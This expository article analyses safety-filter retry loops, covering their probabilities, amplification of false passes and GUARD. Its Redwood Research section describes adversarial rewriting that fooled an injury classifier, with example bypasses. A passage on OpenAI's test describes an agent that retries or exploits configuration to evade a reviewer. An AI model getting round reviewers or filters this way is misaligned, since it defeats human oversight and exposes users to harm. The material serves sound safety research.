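# Resampling a policy's outputs until a learned safety filter approves one, and the failures this causes

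## How a policy, a learned safety filter and a retry loop work together

In resampling with a safety filter, one model proposes outputs and a second model checks each output before anyone sees it or any machine acts on it. The proposing model can be a language model that writes replies or a controller that chooses a robot's movements. When an output fails the check, the system discards it, draws another from the same model and checks again, until one passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Developers can add this check to an existing system without retraining the proposing model. How much safety it adds depends on the mistakes of the checking model, which is itself trained.

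### An example in text and one in robotics

LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, is an early example in text. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, fine-tuned one model both to write replies and to rate them. The model generates several replies and predicts a safety rating for each. The system discards replies whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by predicted quality, weighting sensibleness three times as heavily as specificity or interestingness. It then sends the user the top reply.

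LaMDA's safety filter learned from the ratings of paid online workers, who judged replies in 8,000 dialogues with about 48,000 turns. In some dialogues, other workers had tried to provoke bad behaviour. A reply counted as safe if, for every safety objective, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The filter learned to imitate these majority votes, so it can be wrong where the raters were wrong or where new conversations differ from the ones they rated.

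*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to simulated robots that learn by trial and error. In each state, the controller proposes an action, and a learned function estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, at some point after the robot takes it. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the program draws another action from the controller. A chatbot goes through this procedure once per reply, while a robot repeats it at every time step, and each action changes the state in which the next one is chosen.

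### The loop as an algorithm

The *policy* is the system that proposes outputs, whether text or actions. Write x for the prompt or state and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy proposes output y. An output that the system has drawn but not yet delivered or executed is a *candidate*. The *learned filter* is a trained model that gives each candidate a safety score s(x, y) and approves it if the score reaches a threshold τ. With a *retry limit* of K draws, the loop is:

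```
repeat up to K times:
    draw a candidate y from π(· | x)
    compute its score s(x, y)
    if s(x, y) ≥ τ, deliver y and stop
if no candidate has passed, use the fallback
```

The *fallback* is what the system does when the filter rejects all K draws. The system might return a stock apology, halt or switch to a different controller.

Whether a high score means safe or risky is a matter of convention. LaMDA's score rises with safety, as in the code above. The robots' score rises with risk, so low scores pass. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) uses the same convention as the robots in its formal model of filtered text generation.

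Under the *first-pass rule*, the system delivers the first candidate that passes the filter. Under the *best-approved rule*, it draws N candidates, removes those the filter rejects and delivers the highest-scoring one of the rest. Neither example runs the code exactly as written. LaMDA generates a batch and ranks the approved replies by conversational quality, which it predicts separately from safety. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe redrawing until an action passes, but their robots' program draws 100 times and takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. The program ranks actions by the same risk estimate that it compares with the threshold.

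The *acceptance rate* Z is the probability that the filter approves a single draw:

Z(x) = sum of π(y | x) over all y with s(x, y) ≥ τ

At Z = 0.2, one draw in five passes on average. This pass rate depends on the prompt or state as well as on the policy and the filter. A chatbot may have a Z close to 1 for a question about bread and close to 0 for a question about poisons, so an average over all traffic can hide the prompts for which few draws pass.

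A *verifier* is any model, test or simulator that scores candidates for correctness, task progress or safety. Examples include LaMDA's quality ranking and a program's unit tests. A *safety critic*, such as the function in the robot example, is a learned estimate of the probability or severity of future failure after taking an action in a given state.

A filter can err by approving an unsafe candidate, which is a *false pass*, or by rejecting a safe one, which is a *false block*. Researchers more often write "false positive", but they use that term in opposite senses. For Ball and Haupt, a false positive is an unnecessary refusal. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* also uses the term this way, for a reasonable prompt that the chatbot does not answer. In work on checking code or mathematics, the positive verdict is usually "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker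 approved. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean that a filter rarely rejects good outputs or that it rarely approves bad ones.

Some false passes are isolated and depend on an output's exact wording. Others belong to a *blind spot*, a set of unsafe outputs that the filter consistently approves. For instance, if the people who labelled the training data never saw threats phrased as jokes, the filter may approve nearly all such threats. Checking the same candidate again does not help, because a filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally returns the same result each time.

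### How the loop differs from textbook rejection sampling

Researchers often call this procedure rejection sampling, after a standard method in statistics that carries a proof of correctness. The statistical method draws from a target distribution p when one can only sample from some other distribution q. One finds a constant M such that p(y) ≤ M·q(y) for every y, draws y from q, and accepts it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)). The probability of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is

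q(y) × p(y) / (M·q(y)) = p(y) / M

Summing this over all y gives 1/M. Dividing by that total shows that an accepted draw equals y with probability exactly p(y).

Suppose q produces three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The largest ratio of target to proposal is 2.5, for C, so M = 2.5 and the acceptance probabilities are 0.16, 0.4 and 1. Multiplying each by its proposal probability gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives the target probabilities. The method works because whoever runs it can compute every acceptance probability exactly.

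The safety loop uses a threshold to set the acceptance probability, which is 1 for candidates the filter approves and 0 for the rest. With a perfect filter and no retry limit, returning the first approved candidate would be correct rejection sampling from the policy's outputs with the unsafe ones removed and the safe ones kept in their original proportions. With a fallible filter, the sampling is still exact, but the target becomes the outputs the filter approves, which include unsafe outputs it wrongly passes and exclude safe outputs it wrongly blocks. Raising the retry limit doesn't correct these errors because they come from the filter.

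The best-approved rule differs further from textbook rejection sampling, because it favours high-scoring candidates over other approved ones, but it is still called rejection sampling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say they choose actions by rejection sampling, and Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, use the term for safety filtering in general, with LaMDA as an example.

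### Four responses to a rejected candidate

After the filter rejects a candidate, a system can do one of four things. It can *block* the output and stop there, so a chatbot refuses and an agent or robot halts. It can *redraw*, taking a fresh sample from the same policy on the same input. It can *correct* the candidate, changing it into a nearby output that the filter approves. Or it can *hand over* to a different model or a backup controller.

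Blocking and redrawing produce different failure rates even with the same filter. A blocking system samples the policy once per prompt, while redrawing adds another chance for an unsafe output to pass the filter after every rejection. But when the filter wrongly rejects a good answer, a redraw will often produce another one, whereas a blocking system leaves the user without it.

Correction suits robots better than text. A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as motor torques, and a program can search for the closest list that satisfies a safety constraint. The closest safe sentence is not defined in this way. Deng and colleagues list several approximations for text: editing the one or two problem words, rephrasing a toxic reply, or giving the model criticism so that it revises its own draft. Revision from criticism resembles a redraw, but the policy now has the criticism in its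 input, so the new candidate comes from a different distribution.

The same distinction matters for AI agents that run commands and can see that a command has failed review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that begins just after an automatic reviewer has denied an agent's action. The agent could acceptably end the task or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. An outer program that resamples without telling the policy does something mechanically similar to the retrying that OpenAI penalises when an agent does it knowingly.

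### From early chatbots to current products

Dialogue systems seem to have adopted resampling as a by-product of ranking replies for quality. Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, generated a set of candidate replies and kept the one with the best score for likelihood and length. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Meena's developers added a classifier at serving time that removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates. Because Meena already generated several candidates, it could drop one and still have others to choose from. LaMDA's base model decoded the same way, with 16 independent candidates. The finished system removed candidates that fell below a threshold on a learned safety score, then ranked the rest by a learned quality score.

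In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook used a classifier to block unsafe exchanges, running it over both the user's messages and the bot's replies. When it flagged either, the bot gave a stock apology for not knowing what to say or changed the subject to one of 1,087 topics judged safe. The researchers thought the design's main danger was a poor classifier, because too many false blocks spoil the conversation and false passes let toxic language in. BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot in this line, was released to the public with a classifier that switched to a canned reply. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) notes that every unsafe reply in the deployment data was one the classifier had already missed, so the data over-represented the classifier's weaknesses, as it would for any filtered system.

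Of the documented products, the Gemini app is the closest to LaMDA's procedure. In a July 2024 description, Google said the app drafts several versions of a response, runs a safety check on each, ranks the remaining ones by quality and shows the best. The description does not include how many drafts the app writes, what share of them passes, or what the app does when none passes.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes both blocking a request and handing it to another model. When a safety classifier declines a request, it ends the response with a refusal code, and the developer can route the same request to another Claude model or to a chain of up to three. If they all decline, the last refusal stands. Anthropic advises against resending a refused request to the same model because this usually brings another refusal. For about an hour after a handover, its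 servers try to send later turns of the conversation directly to the substitute model. In the Claude apps, Anthropic switches models by default but blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without switching. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can then edit their message and try again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

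Anthropic's advice concerns its own classifiers and probably does not apply to every filter. These classifiers can refuse before the model writes anything, and they check the model's inputs, including files and search results, as well as its outputs. Resampling changes only the output, so it does not fix a refusal caused by the input.

OpenAI's public accounts also focus on blocking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described an extra check that holds some responses on cybersecurity and biology, then either releases them or shows a notice that the content cannot be shown. Users could choose to retry with a faster, less capable model, but the check did not switch models without telling them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* reports that some API customers get an error code, occasionally in the middle of a streamed response. For agents running on Astra, a monitor pauses potentially unauthorised activity.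 OpenAI may then ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

Neither company describes automatically redrawing from the same model before the user sees a result, though this may still happen internally. Streaming is a practical reason to avoid redrawing, because a product that shows words as the model writes them cannot replace a half-read reply without the user noticing. In 2023, Deng and colleagues called rejection sampling the most common strategy for handling unsafe replies, but they did not count systems. In 2026, Ball and Haupt described replacing the reply with a refusal as a common pattern. Public information about current commercial chatbots fits Ball and Haupt's description better.

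Bharadhwaj and colleagues document resampling for robots in five simulated domains, but their work doesn't show what commercial robots do. They note that some earlier methods for safe exploration assume a default safe controller, which a robot needs before it can hand over control. Their own method doesn't assume one, so it falls back on the least risky action it has drawn.

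## What distribution retrying until approval produces

The extra risk of retrying, compared with blocking, depends on the prompt. For a single prompt, one can calculate it exactly if the system returns the first output that passes, the filter's weights and threshold are fixed, and the draws are independent. Draws are not independent if the policy always picks its most likely output, because it then proposes the same rejected output again and retrying has no effect.

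### The output distribution for one prompt

Fix a prompt x and shorten π(y | x) to π(y). The loop delivers an approved output y on, say, its third draw if the filter rejects the first two candidates and the policy then proposes y. This happens with probability (1 − Z)² × π(y). Adding up the same expression for draws 1 to K gives

P(deliver y) = π(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(K−1)] = π(y) × (1 − (1 − Z)^K) / Z

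for every approved y, and zero for every rejected one. The fallback takes over with the remaining probability, (1 − Z)^K. If Z is above zero, that remainder shrinks towards zero as K grows, and without a retry limit the loop delivers y with probability π(y) / Z. This is the policy's own distribution restricted to the approved outputs, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

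*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves the same result for a different loop, which draws from several models, accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on how much the models agree on it, and abstains after a fixed number of rounds. The proof also applies here because it relies only on each round being an independent repeat of the first.

### Unsafe outputs under blocking and under retrying

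Let b be the unsafe base rate, the probability that one draw for this prompt is unsafe. Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe draws that the filter approves, and g the false-block rate, the share of safe draws that it rejects. A draw is unsafe and approved with probability bf, and safe and approved with probability (1 − b)(1 − g), so

Z = bf + (1 − b)(1 − g)

A blocking system draws once. Summing the output distribution over the unsafe outputs gives the probability that each system delivers one:

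- blocking: bf
- up to K draws: bf × (1 − (1 − Z)^K) / Z
- retrying without limit: bf / Z

The factor (1 − (1 − Z)^K) / Z is also the average number of draws the loop makes. For example, the loop reaches its third draw only if the filter rejects the first two, which happens with probability (1 − Z)². Adding up the probabilities of reaching each draw gives the same sum as before. So for one prompt, the rate of unsafe outputs under retrying is the rate under blocking multiplied by the average number of draws.

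*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the loop's accuracy with unlimited retries on mathematics problems, where the verifier screens for wrong answers instead of unsafe ones. The researchers sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and the formula predicted the loop's accuracy closely. However, they estimated the verifier's error rates from the same answers they used to simulate the loop, which makes the test weaker.

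Comparing retrying with no filter at all is easier in terms of odds. Among approved outputs, the odds of unsafe to safe are

[b / (1 − b)] × [f / (1 − g)]

The first factor is the odds of an unsafe output without a filter, and the second is the filter's effect on those odds. Unlimited retrying is therefore safer than an unfiltered draw if f is below 1 − g, that is, if the filter approves unsafe outputs less often than safe ones. If the two rates are equal, retrying takes longer without changing the odds. If f is larger, retrying is less safe than having no filter. This can happen on a prompt where the filter fails to recognize unsafe answers and also rejects most of the safe ones. Blocking can't raise the probability of an unsafe output above the unfiltered rate, because bf is never larger than b.

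*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) proves a related result for a filter that scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. If the score is the exact probability that the finished reply will be safe, removing low-scoring tokens never makes the reply less safe on any prompt. A learned filter only estimates that probability, so developers have to test whether f is below 1 − g on the prompts that matter.

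### How much retrying can amplify an event

For any set of outputs E, the first-pass rule satisfies

P(the loop delivers an output in E) ≤ min(K, 1/Z) × P(one unfiltered draw is in E)

The loop delivers an output in E with probability equal to the policy's probability of the approved part of E, multiplied by (1 − (1 − Z)^K) / Z. The approved part of E is no more likely than E itself. The multiplier is at most K because it is a sum of K terms, none larger than 1, and at most 1/Z because its numerator is at most 1. The loop's probability of delivering an output in E is therefore at most min(K, 1/Z) times the policy's probability of E. Kalai and colleagues use the same inequality to bound how far their sampler's risk can exceed that of the safest models in its pool.

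The bound holds however bad the filter is. Suppose a policy reveals a password once in a billion draws, and an attacker has altered the filter so that it approves only outputs containing that password. With 100 tries, the loop reveals it at most once in ten million requests. Without a retry limit, the loop eventually reveals it every time, since 1/Z is a billion. The K part of the bound also holds if the filter changes between tries or the system picks among its candidates by score, because the delivered output is still one of at most K draws.

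The bound is useless for outputs that the policy produces often. If 2% of draws are unsafe, 100 tries raise the bound to 200%. The 1/Z part may be tighter, but a developer rarely knows Z for a new prompt and can promise only the K part in advance. The bound also applies only to a single request, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk accumulates over repeated calls.

### Two prompts with the same filter

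The table uses f = 2/2447, about 0.08%, and g = 0.25. These figures come from a filter for injuries in fiction that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested on story continuations, 2.4% of which were injurious. The table covers an easy prompt with b = 0.024, a hard one with b = 0.99, and the limiting case in which the policy produces nothing safe. Its last three columns give the probability that the system delivers an unsafe output.

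| Unsafe base rate b | Acceptance rate Z | Blocking | Up to 100 tries | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.732 | 0.002% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.0083 | 0.08% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.08% | 7.9% | 100% |

On the easy prompt, the filter approves nearly three in four draws, so the loop averages 1.4 draws. Its failure rate is 1.4 times that of a system that refuses whenever the filter rejects the first draw. Retrying reduces safety almost not at all here, and it avoids a refusal about 27% of the time.

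On the hard prompt, the loop with 100 tries averages 68 draws, and its failure rate is 68 times that of blocking. It also delivers a safe reply 51% of the time, against 0.75% under blocking, and reaches the fallback 43% of the time. Whether the loop is better than blocking depends on how much worse an unsafe reply is than a refusal. The loop is still safer than using no filter, because 99% of unfiltered draws would be unsafe.

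At b = 1, every approved output is a false pass. Without a limit on retries, the first approval comes after about 1,200 draws on average.

These figures are illustrations. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure f and g on a prompt where 99% of the policy's outputs are unsafe, and both rates could be quite different there. If the filter approved 1% of the unsafe outputs for the hard prompt and g stayed the same, 57% of the outputs from unlimited retrying would be unsafe instead of 9.7%.

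The same arithmetic applies to repeated requests. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how to predict the number of attempts until a model produces an unsafe response. If the attempts are independent, this number follows a geometric distribution, as does the number of coin tosses until the first head. On the hard prompt, someone who sends 13 requests to the 100-try loop has a better than even chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply. If the system blocks rejected outputs instead of resampling, reaching that chance takes 857 requests.

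Blocking keeps this advantage only if users accept a refusal. A user who resends the hard prompt after each refusal, up to 100 times, and stops at the first answer has the same 5.5% chance of getting an unsafe reply as with the automatic retry loop.

### One prompt and many prompts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) study programs checked by unit tests. They claim that resampling on a single task cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong. Across a collection of tasks, they claim, the share of passing programs that are wrong rises with the number of tries.

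For one prompt, the share of unsafe outputs among approved ones is bf/Z, which does not depend on K. On the hard prompt above, 9.7% of delivered outputs are unsafe with either a blocking system or an unlimited loop, but the blocking system delivers an output on fewer than one request in a hundred. Extra tries make the user more likely to get an output without changing the probability that a delivered output is unsafe.

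Extra tries change which prompts yield an approved output. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of programming task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and 87% of the programs Llama writes for them are correct. The other 42% are hard tasks, for which 13% of its programs are correct. The tests approve every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 3.6% of approved programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard tasks, whatever the number of tries.

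With one try, a program passes the tests on 90% of the easy tasks but only 35% of the hard ones, and 16% of the delivered programs are wrong. Allowing a second try raises the share of wrong programs to 21%. With unlimited tries, every task gets a program, hard tasks make up 42% of the deliveries instead of 22%, and 28% of the delivered programs are wrong. The tests are no less accurate on later tries. The error rate rises because tasks with repeated rejections tend to be hard, and many of them would have received no program after a single try.

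A safety filter produces the same shift. If the system refuses whenever the filter rejects an output, it refuses mostly on prompts where the policy tends to produce bad outputs. These refusals protect users, because approved outputs are least trustworthy on those prompts. Retrying replaces many of these refusals with approved outputs.

Unlike an extra try, a stricter threshold changes the mix for a single prompt. It lowers both f and 1 − g, so the odds improve only if f falls proportionally faster. Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold becomes so strict that almost nothing passes, the loop's accuracy depends on how fast correct and incorrect answers drop out at the very top of the score range. Results at lenient thresholds don't reveal this, because two verifiers can look identical when most answers pass but differ widely when few do.

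### Why an average false-pass rate is not enough

Developers usually test a filter on outputs pooled from many prompts and report one false-pass rate. That rate is sufficient for a system that blocks rejected outputs without resampling. If 2.4% of all draws are unsafe and the filter approves 2 in 2,447 unsafe draws, the system delivers an unsafe output on 0.002% of requests, however the unsafe draws are spread across prompts.

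The share of requests for which a retry loop returns an unsafe output depends on how unsafe draws are spread across prompts. In the table below, f = 2/2447 and g = 0.25 on every prompt, and 2.4% of all draws are unsafe in each row. The rows differ only in which prompts produce the unsafe draws. The last three columns give the share of requests that end in an unsafe output.

| Where the unsafe draws come from | Blocking | Up to 100 tries | Unlimited retries |
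|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, at 2.4% each | 0.002% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| About one prompt in 41, at 99% | 0.002% | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| About one prompt in 42, at 100% | 0.002% | 0.19% | 2.4% |

A test on pooled outputs would give the same error rates in all three rows, but the failure rate of unlimited retrying varies almost 900-fold across them. In the last row, it equals the failure rate with no filter, because retrying continues on every prompt that produces unsafe outputs until one of those outputs passes.

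This happens because a prompt's failure rate is bf times its average number of draws, and prompts with a high b tend to need more draws. The loop therefore tends to make the most attempts on the prompts where each attempt is most dangerous. Multiplying the average of bf by the average number of draws ignores this correlation. In the middle row, that product is about 0.008% under unlimited retrying, but the true failure rate is 0.24%. In practice f will vary between prompts too, so even when the pooled rate is tiny, the filter can approve almost every unsafe output on a few prompts.

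Results from Ziegler and colleagues suggest that acceptance rates vary widely between prompts. Their filters rejected about 25% of random story continuations but 50–60% of the candidates proposed during resampling. If every prompt had the same acceptance rate, the two figures would be about equal. A small group of difficult prompts could account for the gap. For example, if a filter approved 2% of candidates on one prompt in fifty and 76.5% on the rest, it would reject 25% of single draws but 54% of the candidates in a loop with a limit of 100 tries. Differences between the two sets of text might also explain part of the gap.

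There is less evidence on how the unsafe base rate b varies across prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful queries on several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced its single most likely output, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. So b is small but not zero for many queries. Retrying is nearly harmless on such prompts. With the filter from the tables and b = 0.001, fewer than one approved output in 900,000 is unsafe. Most of the danger is on prompts with b close to 1, and counting the queries that got at least one harmful answer does not separate these prompts from the rest.

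To find the loop's failure rate, a developer has to either run the whole loop on realistic prompts and have people label the outputs it delivers, or estimate b, f and g for each prompt.

### Guaranteed generation and the cost of a low acceptance rate

Prompts with a low acceptance rate also take more compute, because an unlimited loop needs 1/Z draws on average. The hard prompt needs 120. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) present GUARD, a method that aims to reduce the number of draws while keeping the outputs close to what the policy would have written.

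Their target is the distribution that unlimited retrying produces, π(y)/Z on the approved outputs. Call it π\*. They show that it is the best possible target by one standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

This is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows as p puts more weight on outputs that are rare under q. For any distribution p that produces only approved outputs,

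KL(p ‖ π) = KL(p ‖ π\*) − log Z

because π(y) equals Z × π\*(y) on those outputs. The last term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p is π\* itself. No other way of producing only approved outputs stays closer to the policy. Relative probabilities survive as well. In Kim and colleagues' example, if the policy is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as that they were first cultivated in Africa, and the filter approves both sentences, the ratio under π\* is still 100 to 1.

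Ordinary fine-tuning can't train a model to produce π\* exactly without retries, because it never brings the probability of a rejected output to zero. Blocking forbidden words as the model writes excludes them but gives a different distribution. Suppose a reply opens with X or Y equally often, and a forbidden word follows X in 90% of cases and Y in 10%. If whole replies containing the word are discarded, 10% of the remaining replies open with X, whereas blocking only the word keeps that share at 50%. Einbinder and colleagues prove that restricting and rescaling the policy's probabilities gives the closest permitted distribution for each single token. As this example illustrates, making the closest choice at every token need not give the closest distribution over whole replies.

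Kim and colleagues also prove that, for some policies and filters, no standard language model can match π\*. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Suppose a policy writes a logic puzzle followed by a guessed solution, and a filter approves only correct solutions. A model that matched π\* would start only with solvable puzzles. Anyone could then test whether a puzzle was solvable by checking whether the model gave it a probability above zero, which would be a quick method for a problem thought to have none. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how close training can come to π\* with an ordinary safety filter.

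GUARD therefore combines training with retries. It trains a second model, the proposal ρ, to approximate π\*, and then redraws from ρ until the filter approves. Write ρ\* for the resulting output distribution and Z(ρ) for the proposal's acceptance rate. Then

KL(π\* ‖ ρ) = KL(π\* ‖ ρ\*) − log Z(ρ)

The left side is the proposal's distance from the ideal. On the right, the first term is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second measures how much retrying is needed. Both are zero or more, so bringing the proposal closer to π\* lowers the upper limit on each. When the proposal is the original policy, the distortion is zero and the retry term equals the whole distance.

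Suppose a policy produces a rejected output 90% of the time, reply B 8% of the time and reply C 2% of the time. Under π\*, the split between B and C is 80 to 20, but the loop needs ten draws on average. A proposal that produces the rejected output 20% of the time, B 72% and C 8% needs only 1.25 draws, which makes the loop eight times as fast. However, it produces B and C in a 90 to 10 split, so C appears half as often as it should. Using natural logarithms, the distance between π\* and this proposal is 0.27, of which 0.04 comes from distortion and 0.22 from retrying (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

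In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, had to write 30-token texts containing the string "amazing". It did so unprompted about once in 435 draws, an acceptance rate of 0.0023. The researchers trained a proposal using 800,000 draws and raised the rate to 0.416, or about 2.4 draws per text. After roughly 1,900 texts, the proposal has saved more draws than its training used. In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, continued stories with sad openings, and a learned classifier had to score the last sentence above 0.98 for positive sentiment. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

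The training method affected both speed and distortion. Fine-tuning on approved outputs from the original policy stalled, partly because so few outputs passed. It worked better to draw training examples from the proposal as it improved, so that approved examples became more common. Prompting the model to include "amazing" raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the word then clustered near the start of the texts, and the texts resembled one another more. They scored 0.44 on a measure of shared two-word phrases, compared with 0.32 for the ideal distribution and 0.34 for the trained proposal. The most effective method used prompting to collect the first examples and then trained on the proposal's own outputs.

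Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD inherits the filter's mistakes. On the hard prompt from the earlier example, π\* puts 9.7% of its probability on unsafe outputs, so a proposal that matched π\* perfectly would deliver an unsafe output on the first draw 9.7% of the time. The rate for the 100-try loop is lower, at 5.5%, because the loop sometimes reaches its retry limit before the filter approves anything.

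Closeness to π\* therefore measures how well the system preserves the policy's behaviour, and a less faithful proposal can be safer. For example, an instruction to be careful might distort the outputs but still lower b, which makes an approved output more likely to be safe. A proposal can also drift towards the unsafe outputs that the filter approves, and its acceptance rate would rise in that case too.

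## Evidence from text and code: taking the first output that passes

Two research groups have tested at length the rule of taking the first output that passes, one on fiction and the other on computer programs, with opposite results. On fiction, a very strict filter cut the estimated rate of unsafe text at least 500-fold with little loss of quality. On programs, extra tries let through so many faulty programs that the best retry limit was often below ten and sometimes zero. Few researchers have measured resampling against newer safety classifiers, and they report small gains.

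### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a task that people could judge easily. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured. The researchers wanted to practise for settings where a single failure would be a catastrophe, so they treated each injury as a catastrophe. They defined an injury as any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, that the new sentence introduced or made worse than the prompt implied.

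The policy was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model that the team fine-tuned on fan fiction. The filter was a 304-million-parameter model that the team trained on 166,210 human-labeled story excerpts. It estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury, so low scores passed. The loop drew up to 100 outputs per prompt and returned nothing if the filter rejected them all.

The researchers set the threshold at the strictest value that left quality almost unchanged. Contractors compared pairs of continuations and chose the better one, with ties counting as half a win. If filtering had no effect on quality, filtered text would win 50% of the time. They required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate to stay above 48%. This gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a sentence passed only if the filter estimated the probability of injury at below about 0.2%.

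The team then ran the whole loop on 5,000 prompts with each of four versions of the filter. Filtered text won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons, with margins of error of about 0.7 points. For one version the interval just excludes 50%, so there may be a real loss of less than one point.

The win rate is near 50% partly because the filter approves about three quarters of ordinary continuations. In those comparisons the unfiltered sentence would have passed too, so neither side has an advantage. Any loss must come from the remaining quarter, where the final filter's overall win rate of 49.4% implies a win rate of about 47.6%. Raters therefore only slightly preferred the sentences that the filter would have rejected. Most stories can continue in many ways without an injury in the next sentence.

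### How often injuries got through

The researchers tested the filter on 100,033 unfiltered continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version of the filter missed two or three of those 2,447. This error rate applies to single draws, and a retry loop can fail more often.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for the loop. They drew 100 more continuations for each prompt to measure that prompt's acceptance rate, then weighted each approved test sentence by one divided by the rate. If the filter approves one draw in ten on a prompt, an approved sentence from that prompt counts ten times. The weighting is needed because difficult prompts supply few approved sentences to the test set, while a loop with enough retries delivers something on nearly all of them. The estimated failure rates were 2.2 to 4.9 injuries per 100,000 deliveries, compared with about 2,400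 per 100,000 without a filter.

These estimates depend on very few misses. The 95% intervals start at zero and reach 5.6 to 10 per 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues think the true uncertainty is larger. The published figures imply that the misses had an average weight between 1.1 and 1.7, so they came mostly from prompts where the filter approved most draws. One more miss on a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate would have had a weight of 100, enough to raise the estimate to about 100 per 100,000. The researchers say they probably overlooked a few misses with high weights, so the low failure rate is well supported only for easy prompts.

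Some prompts were difficult. The filter rejected 50–60% of the continuations that the loop proposed, at least twice the share of random continuations it rejected (see the previous section). The loop therefore needed 2 to 2.5 draws per delivered sentence on average, compared with 1.3 if the filter had accepted 75% of continuations for every prompt.

The researchers also list about 30 prompts, across the four versions, on which the filter rejected all 100 continuations. A dozen such prompts use 1,200 draws, as many as 900 ordinary prompts do. Some make an injury hard to avoid, such as one where a minotaur charges at the narrator and another that ends with a stabbing. Others look harmless, including an explanation of what determines eye colour, a description of a potion made with ginger and honeycombs, and a scene where an angler feels a tug on the hook. The policy is unlikely to have written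 an injury into every continuation of the potion recipe, so the filter was probably rejecting safe ones. A low acceptance rate can come from false blocks as well as from a policy that keeps producing unsafe text.

### Deliberate attacks on the filter

The four versions of the filter differed in how much *adversarial training* they had received. In this method, people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and add them to its training data. Redwood did this in three rounds:

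- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the filter would score as safe.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 passages.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 passages with a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it.

In one attack the researchers recorded, the original passage mentioned a search through more than a hundred bodies, and the filter gave it a 67% probability of injury. After 22 minutes of rewriting, the passage still mentioned the bodies and described them as mummified and rotting, but the filter's probability had fallen to 0.26%.

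Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed for a successful attack. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original filter and 26 minutes to fool the final one, compared with 20 and 44 minutes without it. The number of misses on ordinary text did not change measurably. Attacks that fooled the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

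Most of the injuries that passed were described indirectly. In one miss on ordinary text, a character tells another that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean he was injured, ill or drunk. In an attack on the original filter, a man insists he is fine, a companion tells him to look at his hand, and the next line is "It's your only one!" In an attack on the final filter, a woman who has just arrived in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

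Researchers using the same tool found cruder failures. After about an hour, one of them got the final filter to pass a sentence beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". The rest of the sentence is a recommendation for camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

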